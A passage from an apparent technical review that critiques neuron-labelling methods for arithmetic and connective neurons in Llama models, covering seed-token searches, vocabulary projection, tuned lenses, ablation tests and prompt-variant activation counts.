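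The operations don't follow the prompt in this way. The worked examples contain six subtractions, four additions, two multiplications and no divisions, so subtraction would have come first if they did. The operations in the 20 problems matter more, but Rai and Yao don't report how often each one occurred.

The same seeds produced three times as many subtraction neurons and four times as many division neurons in Llama3-8B as in Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B also solves 45.23% of these problems, compared with 16.83% for Llama2-7B. This is weak evidence that the neuron counts and accuracy are related, because the totals are the same for both models and, with counts as low as 2, a few different answers from GPT-4 would change the ratios substantially.

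A search based on the neurons' effects gives the opposite ranking. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions, and tested the groups by disabling neurons. Their example addition group has 8 neurons, in layers 18 and 19, while their multiplication group has 42, in layers 18 to 21. These sizes depend on the method's settings, so they don't measure how much of the model is devoted to each operation either.

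The multiplication group also supports division and unit conversions, such as 112 km to 68 miles. If the same neurons serve both multiplication and division, separate counts for "multiply" words and "divide" words reflect the model's vocabulary more than how it does arithmetic.

To distinguish the three explanations, someone would have to repeat the search on several random samples of problems, with seed lists of the same length and the same number of problems for each operation.

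### Connectives

The largest category mixes words for the order of events ("first", "then", "next") with words for inference ("therefore", "hence"). The other tokens Rai and Yao list for these neurons include "later" and "subsequently", which are about time, and "however", which marks a contrast.

"So" is ambiguous by itself. It introduces a conclusion in "x is even, so x² is even" and a purpose in "she left early so that she could catch the train", and it expresses degree in "so tired". "Then" can mark the next event or the second half of a conditional, and it is a keyword in some programming languages.

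A neuron may also be tied to a word instead of a relation. Rai and Yao list "then", "THEN" and "Then" as the top tokens for L10N9818, another of their connective neurons. Neurons that respond to one word in the input are common. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), the most frequent type was active more or less only when the current token was a particular word or part of a word. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis counted 5,351 such neurons in an OPT model with 66 billion parameters, the largest they studied. Most of them respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

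Testing whether a neuron encodes a word or the relation it expresses requires inputs that vary one while holding the other fixed. An inference neuron should respond similarly to "so", "hence" and "therefore" when they introduce a conclusion, but not to the "so" in "so tired". A neuron for the word "so" should respond to both uses of "so" but not to "hence" or "therefore".

*Discursive Circuits* (2025) uses a similar design. It keeps the first statement of a pair fixed and changes the connective so that a different continuation becomes correct. The model has to choose between two continuations, and interventions identify the components that drive the choice. The circuits were found with examples from one annotated corpus, the Penn Discourse Treebank, but they also worked on text annotated under two other theories of discourse. This is better evidence for a relation than a word list is, because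 the components had to do more than raise the probability of a connective.

*For What Reason?* (2026) compares causation ("so") with antithesis ("yet"). The early and middle layers mattered most at the connective, and the higher layers at the final token, where the model makes its prediction. Both studies trace layers and connections, so they don't show whether a single neuron can represent a relation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* lists a neuron, L19/N4804-, whose description is conjunctions that indicate contrast, which hints that a neuron can be specific to one kind of connective.

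### Percentages and the "%" sign

Rai and Yao did not search for percentage neurons. "Percentage", "ratio" and "rate" appear only among the further tokens of the calculation neurons, and they don't say which of the 14 neurons promote these tokens. Their table for Llama3-8B repeats the same list word for word, so the list adds no evidence about that model.

The procedure could not return the label "percentage", and it used "%" as a seed for division. The filter would reject a neuron whose top tokens were "%", "percent", "percentage", "pct" and "proportion", because they include only one division seed and no calculation seeds. If "/" were also among the top tokens, the neuron would pass the filter, and GPT-4 would then classify whether it promotes division.

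Treating "%" as a sign for division makes sense in code, where `17 % 5` gives 2, the remainder of 17 divided by 5. In a word problem, "%" nearly always means a percentage, and finding 15% of 80 means multiplying 80 by 0.15. Code also uses "%" for formatting, as in `printf("%d", n)`, where `%d` marks the place to print `n` as a whole number.

Six short texts would be enough to distinguish four kinds of neuron that might have "%" among their top tokens. A tick means the neuron should be active.

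| Text | Percentage | Remainder | Division | The character "%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of 80 | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| fifteen percent of eighty | ✓ | | | |
| `17 % 5` | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| the remainder of 17 ÷ 5 | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| `printf("%d", n)` | | | | ✓ |
| 80 sweets shared among 4 children | | | ✓ | |

The second row matters most for the percentage label because its text expresses a percentage without the % sign. A real test would need many texts of each type, with different numbers and wording.

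These inputs test what the neuron responds to, whereas the seed tokens concern what it promotes. To test promotion, one would disable the neuron where "%" is a likely next token: after "an annual interest rate of 5", after `if (n` in a program, and after `printf("`. Disabling a percentage neuron should make "%" less likely only in the first case, and should also make "percent" less likely after "a rate of five".

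A neuron could easily fail this test by promoting "%" in all three places. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" whether the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output is consistent as a word, but the two Johns share only a name. A search through top tokens could also miss a neuron that detects "%". Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of their word-detecting neurons suppressed the token that activated them, and a "%" neuron that did the same would have the sign near the bottom of its vocabulary projection.

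Other seeds have the same problem as "%". A "-" can be a hyphen or part of a date range, "*" can mark a footnote or emphasis, "x" can give dimensions, and "product" usually means something for sale. Even digits are ambiguous, since 911 can be a quantity or a telephone number. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked six models how similar pairs of numbers are, and the answers reflected their similarity both as numbers and as strings of characters.

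### Number words, comparisons and ratios

Rai and Yao's seed lists could not pick out number neurons. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) searched for these neurons by their activations instead, in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded how each feedforward neuron's activation changed with n. In every model, they found at least one neuron that tracked n closely. The best neuron's correlation with n, measured on numbers they had not used to select it, ranged from 0.68 to 0.98 across models.

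They then compared each neuron's response to digits ("17") with its response to words ("seventeen"). The percentage label needs this kind of test, which changes the notation but keeps the meaning. For neurons with a peak at some intermediate number, the two response curves had correlations of 0.59 to 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models. Random neurons in the same models reached 0.30 to 0.51, so the peaked neurons respond to something that digits and words have in common, but less than the raw figures suggest. The result was weaker in most Qwen models, and in Qwen3-14B the correlation was 0.01.

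The selection rule strongly affected which neurons Wu and colleagues found. A neuron whose activation rises until n reaches 20 and then falls has a linear correlation with n of about zero, however precisely it tracks the number. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation, they found no peaked neurons. With a rule that allowed for a curve, they found hundreds to thousands in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, 23% of the 30 best number neurons were peaked. A seed list is also a selection rule, and Rai and Yao tried only one list for each concept.

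*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) compares representations of numerals and words in the whole residual stream. Llama-3 represented simple sums and products similarly whether they were written in digits or in English ("five plus three"). When the model was about to predict a numeral, its middle-layer representation was in the region occupied by English number words. A single neuron could therefore plausibly work for both notations, though the experiment did not examine neurons.

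*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds neurons for the numeric concept "greater than" without using a list of words. Some feedforward neurons compare two numbers only within particular ranges, and later ones combine these partial results into an almost perfect signal for whether the first number is larger. The later neurons write this signal to the residual stream along a single direction, which affects the model's answer.

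The evidence for neurons that encode ratios is weaker. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained probes, simple models that predict a quantity from another network's internal state. A probe that estimated the two numbers separately became unreliable when they differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15%. A probe trained directly on the logarithm of the ratio, $\log_2(a/b)$, was more accurate at every ratio, so the internal state contains information about the ratio. But the probes read the whole state, so this information could be spread over thousands of neurons, and the model may not use it.

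Shilov and colleagues found a pair of neurons that makes the word "fraction" less likely, but this doesn't show that the neurons encode fractions such as halves or thirds.

### Several languages and several ideas in one neuron

Several neurons promote words in more than one language. The addition neuron L21N7027 promotes "+" and words for "and" in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In the same model, L11N3000 promotes "therefore" and the French "donc". In Llama3-8B, one connective neuron promotes "then" and the Spanish "entonces", and an addition neuron promotes "aggregate" and the Chinese 合 ("to combine").

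These words have almost no letters in common, so spelling can't explain the grouping. Shared meaning could explain it, but so could similar rows in the output matrix, in which case "donc" would be among the neuron's top tokens even if the neuron were never active in French text. To settle this, one could disable L11N3000 while the model writes a French argument and check whether "donc" becomes less likely.

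L27N10751 promotes "+" and "plus" but also "-" and "minus". Rai and Yao call such neurons somewhat polysemantic, meaning that they have more than one meaning, and list this one under addition. Because "-" and "minus" are both subtraction seeds, it should have passed the subtraction filter as well, but it isn't either of their two subtraction neurons. Either GPT-4 accepted the neuron's token list for addition and rejected it for subtraction, or Rai and Yao kept only one label per neuron. In Llama3-8B, L18N10635 also promotes both "minus" and "plus", but their table lists it under subtraction.

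A neuron like this has little effect on the choice between adding and subtracting. Suppose it adds 3 to the logit of "+" and 2.5 to the logit of "-". Relative to a token it doesn't affect, "+" becomes about 20 times as likely and "-" about 12 times. Relative to "-", "+" becomes only about 1.65 times as likely. The neuron mainly makes an operator more likely to be the next token, so "plus or minus sign" would be a more accurate name than "addition".

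Several researchers argue that neurons with many meanings are less of an obstacle than people had thought. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, divide a neuron's behaviour into modes by what it does within the network, and find that most neurons have only one, according to a summary by testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that apparent mixtures are mostly related patterns the network has generalised across, not arbitrary ideas packed together to save space.

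L27N10751 fits that hypothesis well, since plus and minus are obviously related. But this doesn't justify the addition label, because a neuron can have a single coherent role other than the one the seed list suggested. The findings on unrelated concepts don't resolve this, because the doubt is whether the neuron distinguishes two closely related ones.

Describing several themes separately, as Avrahamy and colleagues do with their vocabulary channels, would at least record the minus signs. However, their comparison of descriptions somewhat favours this approach. They told the language model judging the descriptions to let a description win if any of its themes explained the example, and not to penalise it for the others. A description that listed both addition and subtraction would therefore do well even if the neuron only ever took part in one of them.

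Inputs where the next token is a plus or minus sign would be more informative. Two steps from Rai and Yao's worked examples could serve as a first test: "So in total they had 32", which is followed by "+", and "So there must be 74", which is followed by "-". If L27N10751 is about equally active in both, it is a neuron for signs. If it is active only in the first, the addition label may be right, and minus signs may appear in its projection only because their rows in the output matrix resemble those for plus.

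## Whether a neuron's top tokens describe what it does

Even if L27N10751's top tokens were all plus signs, they would describe only part of what the neuron does. Vocabulary projection multiplies a neuron's value vector directly by the output matrix, so it ignores what later layers do with the vector. It also ignores which inputs activate the neuron and whether the activation is positive or negative, and it is unreliable in early layers.

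### The direct path and the indirect ones

When a neuron adds $mv$ to the residual stream, every later layer receives a slightly different input and so produces a slightly different update. Let $U$ be the output matrix and $\Delta F_k$ the change that the neuron causes in the update from a later component $k$. Leaving out the final rescaling, the neuron's total effect on the logits is

$$\Delta\text{logits} = m\,Uv + U\sum_k \Delta F_k .$$

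The vocabulary projection $Uv$ describes the first term, the direct path from the neuron to the output, and leaves out the second.

The missing term can reverse the result. In the worked example with the tokens "plus", "minus" and "dog", neuron 2 had an activation of 1 and the value vector (1, 0), and its top token was "minus". Suppose the next layer has a ReLU neuron with input weights (1, 0) and value vector (−2, 2). The stream is (1, 5), so the new neuron has an activation of 1. Without neuron 2, the stream would be (0, 5) and the new neuron would be inactive.

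| Effect of neuron 2 | "plus" | "minus" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Through the next layer | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Total | +4 | −2 | +1 |

Neuron 2 makes "plus" more likely and "minus" less likely, although its projection ranks "minus" first and "plus" last.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates trained transformers into programs, deals with this by following the path through which a component affects the prediction. If a feedforward layer affects the prediction mainly through a later attention head, the method multiplies the layer's output by that head's matrix before multiplying by the output matrix. The paper warns that leaving out the head's matrix measures a side effect and gives "illusory" interpretations, and that many studies defend this omission only by the plausibility of their results. Rai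 and Yao argue in this way when they defend the addition label for L21N7027 on the grounds that its tokens express the same idea in several languages.

Some neurons may have no meaningful direct effect. In "226 − 68 =", an early neuron might mark 68 as the number to subtract, so that a later attention head can find it. The neuron's effect on the answer would depend on what the head copies from that position, and the neuron's top tokens could be unrelated to this role. *PatchLens* (2026) warns of a similar problem with applying the logit lens to the whole residual stream, since later layers may overwrite the top token and may depend on information that never appears among the top tokens.

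### Early layers and the tuned lens

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, the model its inventor first tried it on, but poorly on several others. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) applied it to the residual stream of models with up to 20 billion parameters. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words, and its average token probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average token probabilities of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits.

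Belrose and colleagues identified two causes. Later layers add something to the stream even on average, so treating their updates as zero gives the output matrix an unusual input. The stream's coordinates also drift from layer to layer, so the same feature can point in different directions at different depths. The tuned lens corrects both with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

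$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

They trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reproduce the model's final predictions without changing the model. The resulting predictions were less biased and closer to the final output.

The offset is the same with and without a given neuron, so the neuron's contribution becomes $U A_\ell v$ instead of $U v$. The matrix $A_\ell$ also captures some of the indirect path through later layers, because it was trained on how states at that layer usually turn into final predictions. But it reflects an average over ordinary text, and later layers may treat a value vector differently when the model is computing a sum.

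A learned lens could also rely on directions that correlate with a prediction but don't help cause it. To check this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens and removed them from the model's residual stream. Removing them tended to have a disproportionately large effect on the model's output too. This supports the lens in general, but its translation of any particular neuron could still be wrong.

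Some useful vectors remain unreadable even with better translation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors, which are differences between a model's average residual stream on prompts with worked examples of a task and on prompts without them. Adding such a vector to the stream can make a model form plurals or past tenses when the prompt contains no examples. With some of these vectors, the model gave the right output more than 90% of the time, yet the vectors' top tokens were incoherent. Nadaf concludes that they carry instructions for a computation rather than directions towards an answer.

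Nadaf also looked at 14 cases in which steering worked although the logit lens could not find the answer in the unsteered model. A version of the tuned lens found the answer in only one of them. Unlike the original tuned lens, this version could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix them. It could not have undone a rotation between layers, so the result doesn't rule out drift. A small neural network trained to find the answer succeeded in five of ten such cases. Function vectors are not neurons, but a value vector is also a fixed direction that the model adds to the stream, so a neuron with meaningless top tokens could affect the output in the same way.

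### The sign of the activation

Avrahamy and colleagues describe a neuron that has two functions, depending on the sign of its activation. Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it has an activation of 2.76 on a line of code full of comparisons, and 2.74 on a sentence explaining that x − y equals x + (−y). When its activation is positive, the neuron promotes "negative", "positive", and dashes and minus signs. On a sentence saying that something "wasn't until 1817", its activation is −4.53, and it promotes "until", "wait" and "wasn't".

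A list of this neuron's top tokens covers only the positive half, which is the weaker half in these examples. Rai and Yao's search could find such a neuron in a passage about signed numbers without giving GPT-4 any information about what the neuron does in a history book.

The obvious fix is to list the tokens at both ends of the projection and label each sign separately. Avrahamy and colleagues write two descriptions for each neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had included the bottom tokens in 2025 but had not distinguished between concepts a neuron promotes and concepts it suppresses.

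### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

A neuron's input weights and value vector can point in unrelated directions. Gerstner and Schütze have a separate class for neurons whose value vector is orthogonal to both the gate and the up vector. Such a neuron's top tokens can't be expected to resemble the text that activates it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example of a feature that is active on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Someone who looked at only its inputs or only its outputs would label it "business" or "war", but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

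To see how common this is, they compared descriptions written from activating text with descriptions written from vocabulary projections for 100 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The projection gives a broader concept | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

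Fewer than half of the descriptions were similar, even though the comparison included only those that had passed both the input test and the output test. The two kinds probably agree less often in an unselected sample. The third row is a particular concern for a neuron with addition words at the top of its projection. The neuron might respond only to prices in a shopping list, for example, and "addition" would then be too broad.

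The same study also tested a third kind of description, based on an intervention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at a high value while the model processed 32 random passages, and recorded which tokens' logits changed most. These changes include the neuron's indirect effects, which a projection leaves out. For feedforward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions from this method passed the input test 74% of the time, compared with 71.2% for projections.

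Adding vocabulary projections to activating text raised the pass rate only from 85.6% to 86.7%, which is within the margin of error. The top tokens seem to add little about a neuron's inputs once a researcher has text that activates it. Combined descriptions were still the best overall because they could also describe the neuron's outputs.

Labels based on activating text can also be poor. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL neurons from passages that activate them. They chose 300 at random from the supposedly best explanations, those with a GPT-4 score of at least 0.8. The neurons were active on only 64% of the test phrases that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted the explanations. One neuron labelled "days of the week"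 responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

The high scores were misleading because GPT-4 computed each one from ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to "2000" but not to "2001" and is labeled "2000 and 2001". The random passages would almost never contain "2001", so the label would usually get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

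They also tested whether the model used the neurons for the concepts in their labels. In one example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with one neuron's activation replaced by the value it would have if the year were 2000. If that activation encodes the year, the answer should change to 2001. For most tasks, replacing the activations of neurons whose labels matched the task worked no better than replacing those of random neurons. Neurons with number labels did somewhat better than random ones.

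Huang and colleagues also selected neurons directly by their response to the relevant tokens, and these had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the causal effect, but that 20% is still hundreds of neurons. They found no task where altering a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. These findings come from an older, ungated model and one labelling method, and the tests could only detect effects on the chosen tasks. Even so, the results show that a label can come from real activations and still be a poor guide to causal effects.

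### Splitting a neuron's weights into several lists

Avrahamy and colleagues use a method called ROTATE to split a neuron's weight vectors into parts they call vocabulary channels. The method evaluates a direction by its kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the standardised token scores, minus 3. Kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and high when a few scores are extreme. For example, it would be about 95 if 1% of the vocabulary had a score of 10 and the rest had 0.

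Two observations provide evidence that kurtosis is a useful signal. Among neurons in Llama2-7B that other researchers had identified as encoding a single concept, the median neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. This is partly expected, because these neurons have clear themes in their vocabulary projections. The second observation is more independent of those themes. In OLMo-2, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so it is learned.

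For a weight vector $w$, ROTATE works as follows:

1. Choose a random vector and use it to define a reflection, which turns $w$ into a new vector $v$ of the same length.
2. Adjust the reflection by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\bigl(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(v, w).$$

3. Save $v$ as a channel, and mask the tokens whose scores lie far from its average.
4. Start again with the remaining tokens, for 50 rounds in total.

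The first term in the loss rewards a peaked distribution, the others penalise moving away from the original weights, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Without masking, the method keeps finding nearly the same channel. It also has to exclude "glitch tokens" from the start, because these barely trained vocabulary entries can have extreme but meaningless scores. Avrahamy and colleagues recovered mostly the same channels when they repeated the procedure from different random starts.

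The main baseline used sparse autoencoders, taking the 15 autoencoder features most closely aligned with each neuron's gate vector as that neuron's channels. Both methods were scored on faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of descriptions that pass the input test. Completeness is how often a language model can match a text that activates the neuron to the right channel when four wrong descriptions from other neurons are included.

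| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 46–71% | 49–60% |
| Autoencoder features | 33–49% | 36–49% |
| Random | 17–25% | 20% |
| Repeated top-token lists | 10% | 4% |

The last row gives results for the simpler method, which repeatedly masks a weight vector's top tokens, 50 at a time. Avrahamy and colleagues tried it on only 20 neurons from Gemma-2. Its completeness of 4% is so far below chance that something other than missing information may be involved.

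The channels contain very different tokens from the plain projection. In a sample of 20 gate vectors, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the plain projection's top 200. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, which is near the middle, so the plain projection hardly distinguishes them from the rest of the vocabulary. Descriptions of random channels had much worse faithfulness scores, which suggests that the optimisation did not just find patterns in the output matrix that have little to do with the neuron.

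Avrahamy and colleagues tested value vectors differently. They gave the model a prompt that repeats words ("cat" after "cat", "hello" after "hello") and replaced the next word's vector with a scaled-up value vector, which encourages the model to put the vector's contents into words. Removing a channel from the value vector reduced the share of that channel's tokens in the output by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel increased that share by 14% to 24% on average, with wide variation. The channels therefore seem to be separable parts of the value vector. However, the test doesn't show what a channel contributes when the neuron is active, because the model received the vector at its first layer in place of a word, whereas the neuron adds it much later to a residual stream that already contains a lot of other information.

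The descriptions built from channels did best on moderate activations. On passages ranked 100 to 500 by activation, they won 63% to 69% of comparisons with descriptions optimised on activating text. On the strongest activations, they nearly tied with a baseline that combined activating text with top tokens. Their advantage on moderate activations makes sense because a description based on the strongest passages reflects little of a neuron's ordinary behaviour.

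ROTATE still searches only for functions that can be expressed in vocabulary tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues exclude, for example, neurons that regulate the model's confidence or track positions. The method may find several number ranges in one value vector, but it is unlikely to find a signal that affects the output only through a later layer.

### Layers 20 and 31 in a three-number sum

A circuit in Llama-3-8B shows how much projection and causal effect can differ. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) examines ten components that take part, or seem to take part, in completing sums of the form "A+B+C=", using 99 prompts that the intact model answers correctly. Three of the components are whole feedforward layers, each with thousands of neurons.

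The researchers projected each layer's output onto the vocabulary and checked whether the correct answer was among the top five tokens. They then set the layer's output to zero and measured accuracy. In a third test, they replaced the layer's output with its output from a prompt with one number changed, and counted how often the model gave the answer to the changed prompt.

| Feedforward layer | Answer in projected top five | Accuracy with the layer at zero | Switches to the other answer |
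|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.1% | 0.737 | 24–27% |
| 29 | 39.4% | 1.000 | 0% |
| 31 | 56.6% | 0.990 | 0% |

Removing layer 20 caused 26 errors in 99 prompts, while removing layer 31, the layer one would pick by projection, caused only one. Some of the 26 errors may come from the abnormal state that zeroing creates. But a second kind of ablation also reduced accuracy, by 0.192, and replacing layer 20's output with its output from another prompt often moved the model to that prompt's specific answer, which general damage would be unlikely to do.

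Layer 20's output does not point toward the answer or a partial sum such as A+B. Khan and colleagues conclude that it builds features that later layers use, so its effect is mostly indirect. Someone searching its projection for number tokens would find little reason to examine it.

Unlike earlier layers, layer 31 is the last layer, so it has no indirect effect on the logits apart from the final rescaling. Its projection therefore correctly describes what it adds to them. But the model usually gets the answer right without this contribution. Redundancy could explain this. If layer 29 and other components have already raised the answer's logit well above the others, removing layer 31's contribution won't change which token has the highest logit.

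The attention heads in the same circuit show how easily this happens. Head L15H31 carries information about the third number, but disabling it alone reduced accuracy only from 1.000 to 0.980. After Khan and colleagues had disabled another head with the same role, disabling L15H31 reduced accuracy from 0.747 to 0.414. Disabling feedforward layers 29 and 31 together would be a similar test. Measuring the correct answer's lead over other tokens would also help, because accuracy doesn't change until another token overtakes the correct one.

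Layer 31 strongly promotes numbers connected with the problem but promotes the correct answer only slightly more than the others, which could also explain its top-five score. On average, it adds 15.67 to the logit of the correct answer, 15.07 to that of A and 14.57 to that of A+B, compared with about −0.16 for a random token. The 1.1 difference between the answer and A+B makes the answer only about three times as likely relative to A+B. A top-five score doesn't show how small these differences are.

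Khan and colleagues also had three language models experiment on the ten components and explain them. Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations correct, but only one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini often treated a projected answer signal as evidence of a causal role.

### What a token list supports

A list of top tokens shows which tokens the neuron directly pushes up, relative to the others, when its activation is positive. How much this direct effect matters depends partly on how many layers follow. L27N10751 has only about four layers after it, so the plus and minus signs in its list are probably a fair guide to its effect on the output. L21N7027 has about ten. L11N3000, the "therefore" neuron, has about twenty, and it is also early enough for drift between layers to be a problem. The connective neurons that Rai and Yao name are all in this region, so the lists are least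 reliable for the largest category in their results.

There is some evidence that the direct path is often a reasonable approximation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed that descriptions based on vocabulary projections often resembled those based on measured logit changes, which include the effects of indirect paths. But they measured those changes by strongly amplifying features on random text, and a neuron at its normal activation in a maths problem may behave differently.

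One could check directly whether L11N3000's top tokens describe its effect. When the model is about to write "therefore", the neuron's activation and value vector can be used to predict how much it should add to that token's logit, once the final rescaling is included. Disabling the neuron at the same point shows how much it actually contributes. If the logit falls by about the predicted amount, the token list describes the neuron's effect there. If the logit falls far more, later layers have amplified the contribution, and if it hardly changes, they have cancelled it.

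## Whether activation follows reasoning or its wording

A list of top tokens doesn't show when a neuron is active. Rai and Yao recorded the activations of their labelled neurons while Llama2-7B processed and generated solutions to word problems, and used the recordings to explain why some prompts work better than others. Their explanation depends on the neurons responding to reasoning. But the neurons could also be responding to the words and symbols people use to express it, since reasoning and its wording occur together in most of the data.

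### Sentence beginnings and equations

Rai and Yao counted a neuron as active at a token if its activation was among the ten largest in its layer. They preferred a rank to a fixed threshold because typical activations differ between layers and between neurons. Exactly ten neurons per layer are therefore active at every token, so a neuron can start to count as active simply because the activations of other neurons fell.

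To find where in a solution the neurons are active, the researchers divided the tokens of one random example into sentence beginnings, equations, numbers and other text. The connective neurons were most active at the beginnings of sentences and the arithmetic neurons in equations. Once active, a neuron stayed active for a few more tokens.

This pattern fits the labels, but it also fits much simpler descriptions. Nearly every step in the prompt and in the model's solutions opens with a connective, so the start of a sentence, the connective and the start of a new inference coincide. A neuron that responds to line breaks would produce much the same plot. Rai and Yao also describe the arithmetic neurons as one group, so their description doesn't show whether the addition neurons respond more strongly to additions than to subtractions.

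### Seven versions of the prompt

Earlier researchers changed one part of the worked examples at a time to see which parts help a model solve new problems. Rai and Yao repeated this with seven prompts of eight worked examples each. In the full prompt, one step reads "So there must have been 21 - 15 = 6 trees." The version without equations leaves out "21 - 15 =", and the version without text keeps only the equation. Another version replaces the 6 with a wrong number, and another replaces it with a name, such as "Dawson". The last two versions use different problems, which need only addition in one and only multiplication in the other.

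| Prompt | Accuracy | Activations of all labelled neurons | Connectives | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16.83% | 1,119 | 226 | 599 | 87 | 98 |
| No equations | 12.58% | 842 | 207 | 449 | 41 | 67 |
| No text | 13.41% | 783 | 85 | 450 | 86 | 73 |
| Addition only | 13.26% | 1,350 | 286 | 651 | 97 | 173 |
| Multiplication only | 13.13% | 1,051 | 212 | 322 | 97 | 229 |
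| Wrong answers | 16.45% | 1,139 | 221 | 601 | 97 | 103 |
| Names for numbers | 7.58% | 1,087 | 240 | 543 | 92 | 97 |

The activation counts come from the model reading the worked examples, and the accuracy comes from the test problems it tries to solve afterwards.

Rai and Yao argue that equations and text in a prompt help because they activate reasoning neurons, since removing either lowers both the number of activated neurons and accuracy. The addition-only prompt activates the most of these neurons but is less accurate than the full prompt, which they attribute to a bias towards one operation.

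Across the seven prompts, the correlation between count and accuracy is only about 0.12, or about 0.33 without the prompt that uses names. The correlation between the neurons' average activation and accuracy is about 0.05. The correlation with count is weak because four of the prompts in the table have accuracies between 12.58% and 13.41%, a range smaller than the standard error of a single score, but counts from 783 to 1,350. The other three have nearly equal counts, but their accuracies run from 7.58% to 16.83%.

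The counts also depend on length, because a longer prompt gives the neurons more chances to be active. Removing the text shortens the first worked solution from 35 words, numbers and signs to 9 but leaves the question unchanged. The total count fell by only 30%, so the labelled neurons may have been active more often per token after the text was removed. Rai and Yao do not correct the counts for length.

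The counts for single operations test the labels more directly. The two subtraction neurons were active 87 times on the full prompt, which contains six subtractions, and 97 times on each of the addition-only and multiplication-only prompts, which contain none. Removing the equations from the full prompt reduced the count to 41. These neurons seem to respond to something that equations have in common, such as the position of an operator or a run of numbers.

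The multiplication neurons fit their label somewhat better. They were active 229 times in the multiplication-only prompt, compared with 98 in the full prompt. But the addition-only prompt also raised their count to 173, up 77%, while raising the addition neurons' count by only 9%, which a bias towards addition would not produce. As printed, the multiplication-only prompt also uses "×" where the full prompt uses "\*", so part of the difference between 229 and 98 could come from the symbol.

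The addition neurons were still active 449 times when the prompt had no equations. Rai and Yao take this as a sign that the model recognises the need for arithmetic even when it isn't written out. But the remaining text is full of numbers and words such as "more", "and" and "total", so neurons that respond to these would give the same result. A list of the tokens at which each neuron was active would help distinguish the two explanations.

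### Names in place of numbers

The prompt with names is the hardest case for Rai and Yao's explanation, because it activates the labelled neurons almost as often as the full prompt but gives less than half the accuracy. They conclude that activating reasoning neurons is necessary but not sufficient for reasoning. In the outputs they examined, the model still reasoned along similar lines, but then used the names as variables and lost track of them.

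In one of their examples, two trains each travel 80 miles one day and 150 the next. The model writes that each train covers "80 + 150 = Dylan miles" and gives "Dylan" as the answer. The model sets up the sum correctly, but a grader who expects 230 marks it wrong, so some of the drop in accuracy reflects the format of the answer. This makes the prompt a weaker counterexample than it first appears, but it also makes accuracy a poor measure of the model's reasoning here.

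The counts can't show that the neurons are necessary, since that would require disabling them. The claim that they are "necessary but not sufficient" is also hard to refute with counts. A prompt with many activations and low accuracy only confirms that activation is insufficient. Only a prompt with few activations and high accuracy would be evidence against the claim. The version without text comes closest to this, with the connective neurons active 62% less often and accuracy down by a fifth.

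As a second measure, Rai and Yao compared all active neurons, labelled or not, at the positions where they had changed the answers with those in the full prompt. On average, 63.05% of the active neurons were the same when wrong numbers replaced the answers, and 14.91% when names did. The accuracies fall in the same order, and Rai and Yao conclude that activation can explain how well a prompt works.

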